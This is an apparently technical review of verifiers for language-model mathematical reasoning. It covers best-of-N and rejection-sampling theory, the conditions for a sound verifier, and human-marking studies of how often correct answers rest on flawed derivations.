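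| N | Divergence bound (nats) | Chance of drawing a top-scoring flawed solution | Chance that the returned solution is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.0% | 96.2% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

Validity peaks at about 98% near N = 16 and then declines. With the 1,860 candidates per problem that Lightman and colleagues drew, the chance of drawing at least one such flawed solution would be 84%. Only experiments can show whether real verifiers have such blind spots, and experiments that optimise against verifiers do find declines at large N.

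The problem comes from taking the maximum, because with enough samples even a tiny advantage in score eventually guarantees that the flawed type is selected. Suppose the system had instead returned the first candidate to score at least as high as the lowest-scoring valid solution. With the same scores, the flawed type would have made up only one in 301 accepted solutions, however long the sampling went on, because a threshold ignores differences above it.

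### What the ROC curve determines

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) works out the results of resampling with any verifier that gives scores. It compares best-of-N with rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above a chosen threshold. The analysis assumes a single problem and a label that sorts its solutions into good and bad. In the paper, a good solution is one with a correct answer, but the proofs work for any two-way label, including whether the derivation is valid.

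At each threshold, the verifier accepts some share *T* of the good solutions and some share *F* of the bad ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *T* against *F* as the threshold falls from so high that it excludes everything to so low that it excludes nothing. If π is the share of good solutions in the generator's output, the chance that an accepted solution is good is

$$\frac{T\pi}{T\pi + F(1-\pi)}$$

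This is Bayes' rule again, with flawed-correct and wrong solutions merged into one bad group. For the process verifier above, *F* is 11.4% on the easy problem and 9.7% on the hard one, so the verifier is slightly better at rejecting bad solutions on the hard problem. The valid share still falls from 77% to 33% because good solutions are much scarcer there.

Raising the threshold means moving toward the lower left corner of the curve, where both *T* and *F* approach zero. What matters there is their ratio, which approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, *T*′(0). Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a smooth curve starting at the origin, best-of-N and rejection sampling approach the same limit as the number of samples grows:

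$$\frac{T'(0)\,\pi}{T'(0)\,\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

The limit is 100% only if some threshold admits valid solutions and no invalid ones, or if the slope is infinite. An answer check on the easy problem accepts every valid solution and one in seven of the invalid ones. If the system breaks ties at random, the slope is 7 and the limit is 75%, as before. For the limit to reach 99% on the hard problem, the slope would have to be 1,881, which means a valid solution would have to be 1,881 times as likely as an invalid one to receive one of the very highest scores.

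In the one-in-1,000 example, the highest scores all belong to flawed solutions. The curve's slope at the origin is therefore zero, and so is the limit. The curve then rises steeply, which makes it non-concave (a concave curve never gets steeper as the threshold falls). Dorner and colleagues prove that with a binary label and a concave curve, best-of-N never gets worse as N grows. They also prove that with a concave curve, rejection sampling does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples.

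A good result at small N doesn't show that the curve is concave. For N = 2, accuracy depends only on π and the area under the curve, which is the chance that a random good solution outscores a random bad one. In the one-in-1,000 example this area is 99.9%, but accuracy still tends to zero as N grows. Dorner and colleagues show that any best-of-N results up to a given N, if their limit is below 100%, are compatible, to within any margin of error, with an eventual accuracy of either 0% or 100%. Concavity rules out collapse, but it doesn't let anyone predict how high accuracy will go.

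They checked the formulas by sampling and scoring 1,000 responses to each of a few questions, and the predictions were close. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Since they graded final answers, the results confirm the formulas but don't measure whether the reasoning was valid.

The same limit may apply to training. Suppose a generator is trained by reinforcement learning to produce solutions the verifier accepts, with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal result is the distribution that rejection sampling produces. An ideal generator trained on the answer check would still write valid solutions 75% of the time on the easy problem. Actual training can produce a different distribution, which has to be determined by experiment.

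### When best-of-N is provably suboptimal

It takes a great many samples to draw an ROC curve near the origin. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what best-of-N can promise when all one knows about the verifier is its average error. Let *r*\* be a solution's true quality and *r̂* the verifier's score. Their measure is the mean squared error over the generator's own outputs:

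$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]$$

The other ingredient is coverage, written *C*. It measures how much more often an ideal system would produce its solutions than the generator does, on average. An ideal system could simply return a random valid solution from the generator's own repertoire, and then *C* is 1/*v*, or 3.3 on the easy problem and 20 on the hard one. Leaving out constants, and with quality running from 0 to 1, the shortfall of best-of-N compared with the ideal system is at most about

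$$\frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term is the risk that none of the N candidates is good, and it shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of picking a candidate that the verifier scores too highly, which keeps growing with N.

The square root of N arises because the verifier's errors do the most harm on solutions that the generator writes about once in N samples. These solutions turn up in most batches of N but are too rare to raise the average error much. Overrating them by Δ adds only Δ²/N to the mean squared error, so Δ can be as large as √(Nε²) while the mean squared error stays within ε². Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall does grow this way in some cases.

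They also prove that in some cases the shortfall of best-of-N is at least on the order of ε^(2/3) for every N. Their own method achieves a shortfall on the order of ε, and no method can guarantee a smaller order. If ε² is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.10 and ε is about 0.03.

This gap arises when the ideal system would write particular solutions far more often than the generator does, even though the average ratio *C* is small. If the ratio is bounded for every solution, best-of-N with a well-chosen N matches the best possible rate apart from a logarithmic factor. This result applies to a plain valid-or-invalid standard, because the ratio is then 1/*v* for every valid solution, and the well-chosen N is about (1/*v*) log(1/ε). In the one-in-1,000 example, this gives 12 on the easy problem, close to the true optimum of 16, and 69 on the hard one.

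Nobody using the system knows *v* or ε for the problem at hand, so a single N for all problems will be too small for some and too large for others. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes the related point that finding exactly how far a sampling method falls short requires combining the ROC curve with the generator's coverage.

Huang and colleagues' alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, draws a solution at random, weighting each one by how far its score exceeds a cutoff. A solution with an extremely high score gets more weight than one with a good score, but only in proportion to the difference, so it can't be chosen every time. The guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows, and a separate setting controls how cautious the method is.

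This protects against rare errors at the top of the ranking, but not common ones. An answer check on the easy problem gives full marks to the 10% of solutions that are flawed-correct, so if *r*\* stands for validity, ε² is 0.1. Ignoring constants, the guarantee then allows a shortfall of more than half, and the actual shortfall is 25%. No rule that chooses by score can separate two kinds of solution that get the same score.

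### What a sound verifier guarantees

A sound verifier never accepts an invalid derivation, so *a*_f and *a*_w are both zero and every accepted solution is valid. This holds for any mix of solutions, however hard the problems are, however many candidates the system draws, and however long the generator trains against the verifier. Breaking the derivation behind an accepted answer would always lead to rejection, which also settles the behavioural question. Causal dependence remains open because the generator could have recalled the answer.

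A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so to be useful, a sound verifier must also accept valid derivations reasonably often. If it accepted only 1% of them on the hard problem, the system would need 2,000 samples on average to get one accepted solution, but that solution would be valid.

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a verifier can add when it checks each step as the generator writes it. If a generator's next step is correct with probability 0.2, provided that all earlier steps are correct, it will write a correct ten-step derivation about once in ten million attempts. If it can retry each step until a perfect verifier accepts it, it needs five tries per step on average, or about 50 for the whole derivation.

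The verifier's mistakes accumulate in the same way. Suppose 20% of proposed steps are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct steps and 1% of incorrect ones, independently on each try. Then 0.18/(0.18 + 0.008), or 95.7%, of accepted steps are correct, but only 65% of ten-step derivations are correct throughout. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that seemingly harmless errors in a learned verifier can become catastrophic as a solution grows.

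Balcan and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of mistake. A soundness mistake is accepting an incorrect step, which the system will then build on. A completeness mistake is rejecting a correct step, after which the generator can usually try again. Their system outputs either a derivation or "I don't know". They prove that the chance of an incorrect derivation depends only on the verifier's rate of soundness mistakes, while completeness mistakes add to the chance of "I don't know". If training produces a fully sound verifier, the chance of an incorrect derivation is zero.

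### Learning a sound verifier from examples

Programs that check formal proofs can be sound by design. A verifier for derivations in ordinary language has to learn from examples, and the question is how many it needs to be sound.

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, assume that a perfect verifier exists somewhere in a finite collection *H* of possible verifiers, and that the learner has to find it or something close to it. In the simplest version, the examples are random derivations with the first wrong step marked. Any verifier with an error rate above ε survives *m* examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. To make it unlikely (probability below δ) that any such verifier in *H* survives, it is enough to have

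$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\log|H| + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

For about a million possible verifiers (2²⁰) and ε and δ both at 1%, this is roughly 1,850 examples. Because of the logarithm, a thousand times as many possible verifiers would require only about 700 more examples.

But this guarantee covers only derivations like those in the training data. If a generator receives feedback that step 4 was rejected, it will change that step and try again until something passes. The feedback therefore shifts the submitted derivations away from the original distribution. An average error rate of 1% also doesn't rule out a one-in-1,000 flaw that best-of-N tends to select.

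Balcan and colleagues then ask for a verifier that, on most problems, rejects every possible faulty derivation. The number of training problems this requires depends on how many correct derivations each problem has. If there are only a few, and the training data contain all of them, the learner can generate its own negative examples by taking every possible wrong next step at each point in a correct derivation. The number of problems needed is then still logarithmic in the size of *H*.

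If there are many correct derivations and the learner sees just one at random for each problem, it can still avoid accepting any faulty ones. It keeps every verifier in *H* that accepts all the examples so far, and accepts a new derivation only if all of these verifiers do. This works because the perfect verifier is always among them. But to accept most of the correct derivations as well, the learner may need a number of examples proportional to |*H*|, on the order of a million where about 1,850 were enough before.

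No learner can avoid this in general. The proof divides all possible derivations into |*H*| groups and makes one group, chosen at random, faulty. Each correct example shows only that its own group is safe. After |*H*|/4 examples, a learner that accepts at least half of the correct derivations must accept some from at least a third of the groups it hasn't seen. The faulty group is among them with probability at least one third. Natural language may not be this difficult a case, but an unusual fallacy that resembles nothing in the training data poses a similar problem.

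Structure in *H* can reduce the number of examples needed. If each possible verifier is a list of permitted moves, 20 moves give about a million verifiers, but a learner that permits only the moves it has seen in correct derivations needs a number of examples proportional to 20. Such a verifier would never accept candidate B, because no correct derivation cancels digits. But it would have to recognise what kind of move each sentence makes, which is much of the difficulty with ordinary language.

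*Verify to Amplify* analyzes a verifier that is allowed to make a few soundness mistakes while it learns. The verifier judges derivations one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary, and learns the correct verdict after each one. If it follows the majority of the remaining candidates in *H*, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most log₂|*H*| mistakes, or 20 for a million candidates. A verifier that must never make a soundness mistake might eliminate only one candidate per mistake and make |*H*| − 1 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct derivations.

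The worst-case number of mistakes falls quickly as more soundness mistakes are allowed. For 2²⁰ candidates, allowing one soundness mistake lowers the worst case from 1,048,575 mistakes to at most 1,447, and allowing two lowers it to 184. The example that forces a perfectly sound verifier to make the maximum number of mistakes contains only one faulty derivation. A verifier allowed one soundness mistake can accept everything until that derivation appears, and its one mistake then identifies the faulty derivation. If one accepted error is tolerable during training, requiring perfect soundness risks many more mistakes than necessary.

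How the verifier gets its training data also matters. Balcan and colleagues construct a case where training on transcripts of a generator working with an expert verifier fails. After someone rejects a correct step, their generator often proposes a particular wrong step that it otherwise almost never writes. The expert never rejects a correct step, so the transcripts almost never contain this wrong step. The learned verifier does reject some correct steps, and its training gives it no basis for rejecting the wrong step that often follows. In this construction, unless the verifier rejects a constant share of correct work, its soundness error after *m* transcripts is at least on the order of *d*/*m*, where *d* measures the complexity of the collection *H*. Training on the verifier's own interactions reduces the error to about 1/*m*, apart from logarithmic factors.

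All these results assume that *H* contains a perfect verifier. This is often true for formal puzzles, but nobody has shown it for a neural network judging prose. If *H* has no perfect verifier, the results don't guarantee soundness.

### The acceptance rates have to be measured

The values of *a*ᵥ, *a*_f and *a*_w for an actual verifier have to be measured, because this mathematics doesn't determine them. They can also change with the generator, so measuring them once isn't enough. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models as verifiers on nine benchmarks. They found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong solutions written by themselves or related models, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from unrelated models.

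Lu and colleagues predicted the improvement from resampling by subtracting the generator's own accuracy from the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Across 144 pairings of generator and verifier, the prediction matched the actual improvement well, and more closely with ten attempts than with three. So the Bayes calculation works in practice when the rates are known.

But they defined correctness by the answer, as most such studies do, which groups valid and flawed-correct solutions together. On the easy problem, the process verifier that accepts 90% of valid and 50% of flawed-correct solutions accepts 80% of all solutions with right answers. A verifier that accepts 80% of each group would have the same measured rates, and both would return right answers 91% of the time. Yet 77% of the solutions accepted by the process verifier would be valid, compared with 69% for the other. Someone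 would have to grade the derivations to tell the two verifiers apart.

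## What human markers find in solutions with correct answers

Uesato and colleagues built ten systems on the same 70-billion-parameter language model, varying how they trained the generator and how they chose among its solutions. For each system, they took 200 GSM8K test problems that it had answered correctly and had two people read every solution. Using the dataset's worked solution for comparison, the markers looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that contains an incorrect statement or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right solution. To qualify, markers had to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions where three of the researchers agreed on it, and only 21 of 91 candidates did.

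### Choosing among solutions with the same answer

One generator learned by imitating the dataset's worked solutions. Under majority vote, the system found the most common answer among its 96 solutions and returned a random solution that reached it. With a verifier, the system chose the answer by a vote weighted by the verifier's scores and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it. If the scores favour sound derivations, returning the highest-scoring solution instead of a random one should lower the trace error rate.

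The share of correct-answer solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 11.4% under majority vote to 4.4% with an ORM and 3.5% with a PRM. In 200 solutions, that is about 23, 9 and 7 flawed ones. The gap between the two verifiers is too small to mean much, particularly as the PRM started as a copy of the ORM and was then trained on only 1,560 hand-marked solutions.

Majority vote returned about 7.8 valid solutions for every flawed-correct one. ORM selection returned about 21.7, a ratio 2.8 times as high, although the ORM's labels recorded only final answers. This comparison may understate the ORM's effect, because the ORM system also answered more problems correctly, and the additional ones were probably harder.

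Uesato and colleagues also found that, averaged over all steps, the ORM's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. This fits their idea that steps are easier to judge than answers.

Part of this gap arises because some solutions start correctly and go wrong later. Their early steps have the human step label "correct" but the answer label "incorrect". A verifier that can't predict the later mistake will score those steps highly and so agree with the step labels. The last step is a better test, because there the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning. The ORM still agreed more with the step labels there, so it was giving low scores to some of these solutions. However, the comparison used only 162 solutions, and few of them can have been of this kind.

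### Errors that both markers saw

The trace error rates are averages over two markers who often disagreed. The last two columns below show how much this matters.

| Generator trained on | Selection | Wrong final answers | Trace error rate | Both markers saw an error | At least one did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% |
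| Worked solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% | 2.1% | 22.8% |

The markers gave the same verdict on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.34. On the training data, which included many wrong answers, kappa was 0.915 for locating the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues explain that a wrong answer usually results from a clear mistake, while the errors in a solution with a right answer can be subtle.

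ORM selection reduced the errors that both markers saw by a larger proportion than those that only one saw. For the generator trained on worked solutions, errors that both saw fell from 4.8% to 0.6%, or from about ten solutions in 200 to one, while errors that only one saw fell from 13.2% to 7.7%. For the generator trained on final answers only, errors that both saw fell from 7.9% to 2.1%, but errors that only one saw fell only slightly, from 23.8% to 20.7%. The markers therefore disagreed about most of the 12.4% that remained after selection.

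Five randomly chosen examples from this last generator show what the markers saw. In one, a baker has a target of 120 crates and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracts that from 120 to get 65. It then treats 65 as the number sold and subtracts again, reaching the right answer, 55, because the two errors cancel. In another, the model misplaces a decimal point and concludes that a leaking boat took on 1.6 litres, but gives the correct final answer, 16.

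Two of the other examples are much less serious. One marker objected to a blank line before the final answer, and Uesato and colleagues say they would have passed that solution. Another objected to a step where the calculator had written $0.10 as 0.1000000000000002. The face-mask solution with "2 days in a day" also came from this generator, whose training rewarded only final answers and not whether a reader would accept the sentences leading to them.

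### Training on answers and training on reasoning

The generator trained on final answers never imitated the worked solutions. It started as the base model prompted with five examples, and each round trained it on all of its own solutions that passed the answer check. It ended up with almost as many right answers as the imitating generator but a much higher trace error rate. ORM selection also helped it less, improving the ratio of valid solutions to flawed solutions with correct answers by a factor of only 1.7.

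A more cautious reading of this result is that an answer check does little to correct faulty reasoning the generator already produces. Uesato and colleagues didn't measure the prompted model's trace error rate before training, so the result doesn't show that rewarding answers made the reasoning worse. When they applied the same answer-based training to the imitating generator, the rate rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant, and ORM selection then reduced it to 3.7%.

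Training the prompted generator against the ORM's scores instead of the answer check lowered the trace error rate after ORM selection from 12.4% to 5.5%. Starting from the imitating generator, the rate was 3.4% when the ORM was used for both training and selection, and 3.8% when the PRM was used for both. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a low trace error rate requires either feedback on the process or a learned verifier that imitates that feedback.

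Sound derivations may also make wrong answers easier to detect. When the system declined the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest, the share of wrong answers among the rest fell about fivefold for the imitating generator (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM) and about threefold for the generator trained on final answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the verifier can judge an answer more reliably from its steps when sound steps usually accompany right answers, though they say this needs further study.

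*PRIME* includes a more recent comparison, in which Wang and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, using the open model GPT-OSS-120B as verifier. One version rewarded correct final answers alone, while the other also required the verifier to find the derivation sound. The stricter reward raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 37.1% to 41.7% for the smaller model and from 43.2% to 47.1% for the larger. The larger model improved from 28.9% to 37.1% on the 2024 AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but fell from 41.3% to 31.6% on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions. Checking reasoning during training therefore usually produced more right answers, but the scores don't measure whether the derivations improved, because they count only final answers.

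Uesato and colleagues warn that an ORM may replace a PRM only where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. This condition plausibly holds for grade-school arithmetic but is doubtful for harder mathematics.

### Harder problems and more samples

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people mark solutions that verifiers had selected from up to 256 candidates. The problems came from AIME (90 problems), the MATH collection of high-school competition questions, and the olympiad-level Omni-MATH. Some systems used best-of-N or a score-weighted vote with a 72-billion-parameter ORM. Others used a tree search, in which a PRM scores partial solutions and the system extends the promising ones.

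The markers failed a solution with a correct answer if it skipped essential steps, made a logical or conceptual error, or miscalculated, but they could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer. One solution by Llama-3.1-70B to an AIME problem has seven steps with headings, such as deriving a formula and then simplifying it, but it never writes the formula down and just gives the correct answer, 245. Another solution, by a smaller mathematical model, evaluates ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as 3.318. The true value is 3.847, but the answer is still correct because the problem needs only the whole-number part.

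Accuracy generally rose with the number of candidates, whether measured by final answer or by human marking, but the gap between the two measures persisted for every number of candidates and every selection method. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that drawing more samples does not effectively reduce solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning.

This result can hold alongside the fall from 11.4% to 4.4% on GSM8K, though the two seem to conflict. Suppose a generator answers 40 of 100 problems correctly with one sample each, and 4 of the 40 solutions are flawed. With 256 samples per problem, a verifier reduces the flawed solutions to those 40 problems to 2. It also finds correct answers to 15 harder problems, but 6 of those solutions are flawed. The gap between correct answers and sound solutions has grown from 4 points to 8, even though the verifier chose better derivations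 wherever it had a choice. Wang, Yang and colleagues' curves combine the two effects, so they show what a user would receive but not how well the verifier separates A from B on a given problem.

The share of right answers with flawed derivations also depended on the generator and the problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B with best-of-256 selection, the share rose with dataset difficulty. On AIME, it was higher for general-purpose models than for mathematical ones, and even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower share than Llama-3.1-70B. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this to the Llama model's skipped steps and logical errors. But the models didn't solve the same problems, and a generator that gets only the easier ones right will tend to look sound.

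They also looked at pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of the N candidates has the right answer. This is the accuracy a perfect answer check would achieve, and researchers often treat it as the ceiling for any verifier. Pass@N was far above best-of-N when judged by final answers, but the difference was considerably smaller under human marking. Many of the right answers the verifier failed to select therefore had no valid derivation, and a better verifier could not have supplied one.

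### How common flawed-correct solutions are

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most careful count of solutions that reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. It contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first error. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The researchers selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, and balanced the selection so that neither the weakest nor the strongest models dominated.

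The markers had doctoral-level training in mathematics, but they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions and told them to check each step themselves. Three experts read each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same verdict, including the same location for the first error. The researchers discarded solutions on which no three agreed, about 30% overall.

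| Problems | Right-answer solutions | With an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (high-school competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

No generator stood out as much worse than the others, and all had higher error rates on harder problems. No verifier had selected these solutions, so if a verifier checked only the answers, 96.5% of the solutions it accepted would be valid on GSM8K and 48.2% on Omni-MATH. To raise the Omni-MATH share to 95%, a verifier would have to accept valid solutions at about 20 times the rate of flawed-correct ones. For the ORM on GSM8K, that ratio was 2.8.

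The discarded solutions make these shares less certain. If 30% of the right-answer solutions to OlympiadBench problems were discarded, the true share with errors could be anywhere from 23% (if all the discarded ones were valid) to 53% (if none were). It is probably above 32%, since solutions with errors took more markers to settle than valid ones did.

The generators in both of these studies write fairly short solutions. Newer reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, work through a problem at much greater length before answering. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, had graduate students with competition experience mark solutions by two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Each annotation went through three rounds of review, with a different expert each time. The models got 117 of 146 problems with a definite answer right, but the markers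 found the reasoning sound in only 58 of those 117 solutions (49.6%).

Among solutions with correct answers, 28 of 52 were sound for problems from the preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 30 of 52 for problems from an online collection, and none of 13 for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper's text gives 57.7% as the share of flawed solutions from the online collection, but its table gives that figure as the share of sound ones, and only the table agrees with the total. With 13 solutions, a true rate of up to about 20% could still produce a zero.

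Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the problem and the steps before it. This is hard to do on olympiad questions. A question might ask for all functions that satisfy some equation, and a model can find the right function by trying a few simple ones. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that there are no others, and the final answer doesn't show whether the model has done that.

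*PRIME* uses college-level problems that extend to physics, chemistry, biology and engineering. Its 17% is a share of all the responses the experts annotated, including those with wrong answers, so the trace error rate must be higher. If 60% of the responses had right answers, for instance, it would be 28%. One flawed response uses the formula for a circle's circumference to find its area, and gets the right value, 4π, because the radius happens to be 2.

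### Right answers with nothing leading up to them

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators examined solutions with correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on final answers alone, and sorted the flaws they found into six types.

| Type of flaw | Count |
|---|---|
| Applies an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by *x* when *x* might be 0 | 34 |
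| Uses an invalid method that works for these particular numbers | 22 |
| Checks a few cases and asserts a general rule | 21 |
| Jumps to the right result with no derivation (a "Miracle Step") | 21 |
| Assumes something unproven that happens to be true | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Their example of a numerical coincidence is cancelling the sixes in 16/64, so candidate B belongs in the second row. Candidate E belongs in the last row because its average of 5 km/h is never used.

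Mang and colleagues suspected that Miracle Steps come from answers the model can reach without reasoning. To test this, they made the model give only a final answer and listed its 64 most likely answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of those with the other types of flaw.

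They thought it unlikely that the problems were easy or the answers easy to guess. The model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems in a single attempt even when it could write out its reasoning, and the possible answers ranged from three-digit numbers to functions. They concluded that the model had probably memorised some answers during its original training. The evidence is suggestive, but 64 guesses is a lot, and with only 21 Miracle Steps in the sample, the gap between 83% and 63% amounts to about four solutions.

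The same model's results show how misleading pass@N can be. With 1,024 samples for each problem of the 2024 AIME, its pass@N was about 58%, but this fell to 26.7% when the count also required sound reasoning. Mang and colleagues then trained a model with a verifier that scores the whole derivation against a rubric written for each problem. The stricter figure rose to 62.6% and Miracle Steps fell by 71%, but the two counts still differed by 21 points.

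They also gave stronger models 32 questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates don't apply to ordinary problems, because the selection favours questions whose answers are easier to reach than to justify. They do show that capable models can also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest generator for which any of these studies reports a separate rate.

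### Why the counts disagree

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare several models' solutions to 500 MATH problems with reference solutions. They describe the chance of a mismatch between answer and reasoning as "extremely low across all models". They argue that invalid reasoning rarely produces the right answer because mathematical problems have so many possible answers.

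By contrast, a generative reward model's task can have only two possible answers. The model reads two responses to a request, writes a critique and says which response is better. When the models chose correctly, their critiques were still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. Here the judge scored each critique by its similarity to one written by a person, a method that matched hand labels on 80% to 94% of 49 test cases, depending on the version. These models are verifiers rather than generators, but the result supports the general point that right answers are weaker evidence of sound reasoning when guessing is easy.

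The number of possible answers can't be the whole explanation. Olympiad problems have as wide a range of answers as those in MATH, yet human markers found flaws in the solutions behind about half of the correct answers. A wide range makes a blind guess unlikely to succeed, but a model can still reach the correct answer by recalling it, extending a pattern from three cases, or assuming without proof that a triangle is equilateral when it is.

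| Source | Problems | Marked by | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | GSM8K | Two people, averaged | 11.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GSM8K | Three experts in agreement | 3.5% |
| Zheng and colleagues | MATH | Three experts in agreement | 18.8% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | MATH | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Extremely low" |
| Zheng and colleagues | OlympiadBench | Three experts in agreement | 32.2% |
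| Guo and colleagues | Olympiads and similar | Graduate students, three rounds | 50.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Omni-MATH | Three experts in agreement | 51.8% |

Difficulty explains most of the pattern, but it can't explain the two disagreements about the same kind of problem. On GSM8K, the generators in *ProcessBench* were two years newer, which may account for some of the difference. But if Uesato and colleagues had counted only the errors that both markers saw, their figure would have been 4.8%, so the rule for combining verdicts is enough to explain most of it.

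On MATH, the choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of generator. The experts in *ProcessBench* counted a missing justification as an error if it affected the solution's validity. A model that compares a solution with a reference may accept the same omission because the intermediate results agree. The *ScalePRM* experiments suggested that knowing the right answer makes model checkers more willing to accept flawed steps, and it may influence people in the same way. Most of the human markers had reference solutions too, so their error counts could also be too low. None of these studies had people and a model mark the same MATH solutions, which would show how much of the difference in counts is due to the judge.

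The standards also differ in what they treat as a flaw. Of the 131 flaws that Mang and colleagues counted, 49 were unchecked conditions or errors that made no difference to the answer, and a lenient marker might excuse many of them. *PRIME* gives model verifiers even more lenient instructions. They are to presume that the process is correct unless they find a fundamental error, and to count it as correct if a solution shows no working, such as a bare "245".

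## Tests of whether verifiers respond to errors in the reasoning

Marking derivations by hand is slow, so most researchers compare verifiers by how often each one chooses a candidate with the right final answer. One generator writes N candidates for each problem, and every verifier chooses from the same set.

### Best-of-N contests

Lightman and colleagues popularized process reward models (PRMs) with a comparison on 500 MATH problems. Their PRM selected a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for their outcome reward model (ORM) and 69.6% for majority vote. The following year, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues reported that a generative verifier raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4% and outperformed verifiers that output only a number.

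These results suggested that step labels are better than answer labels and that a written check is better than a bare score, but the evidence came mostly from mathematics. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, repeated the comparison in 14 subject areas, including law, history and engineering, using multiple-choice questions with ten options. They trained four verifiers from the same base model. Two are discriminative, meaning they output a score directly, and one learned from answer labels and the other from step labels. The other two are generative. The generative ORM writes a check and then judges the answer, while the generative PRM judges each step, stops at the first one it finds wrong, and then judges the whole solution.

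The table gives the percentage of right answers with best-of-16 selection, for candidates from five generators.

| Generator | Majority vote | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Right answer among the 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | **65.3** | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | **64.6** | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | **70.0** | 64.3 | 85.9 |
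| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | **70.1** | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | **76.0** | 73.8 | 90.2 |

The generative ORM performed best with every generator. The two discriminative verifiers were always within a point of each other, so step labels gave no visible advantage. The generative PRM performed worst of the four verifiers with three of the five generators. In mathematics, Lee and colleagues reproduced the earlier result that a discriminative PRM beats a discriminative ORM, though the generative ORM was still slightly ahead of the generative PRM. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether PRMs' advantage extends beyond mathematics.

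### Why the process verifiers fell behind

One explanation from Lee and colleagues is that a PRM has more chances to make a mistake on a longer solution. If it passes 95% of valid steps and its mistakes are independent, it passes every step of a valid five-step solution 77% of the time, but every step of a valid twenty-step solution only 36% of the time.

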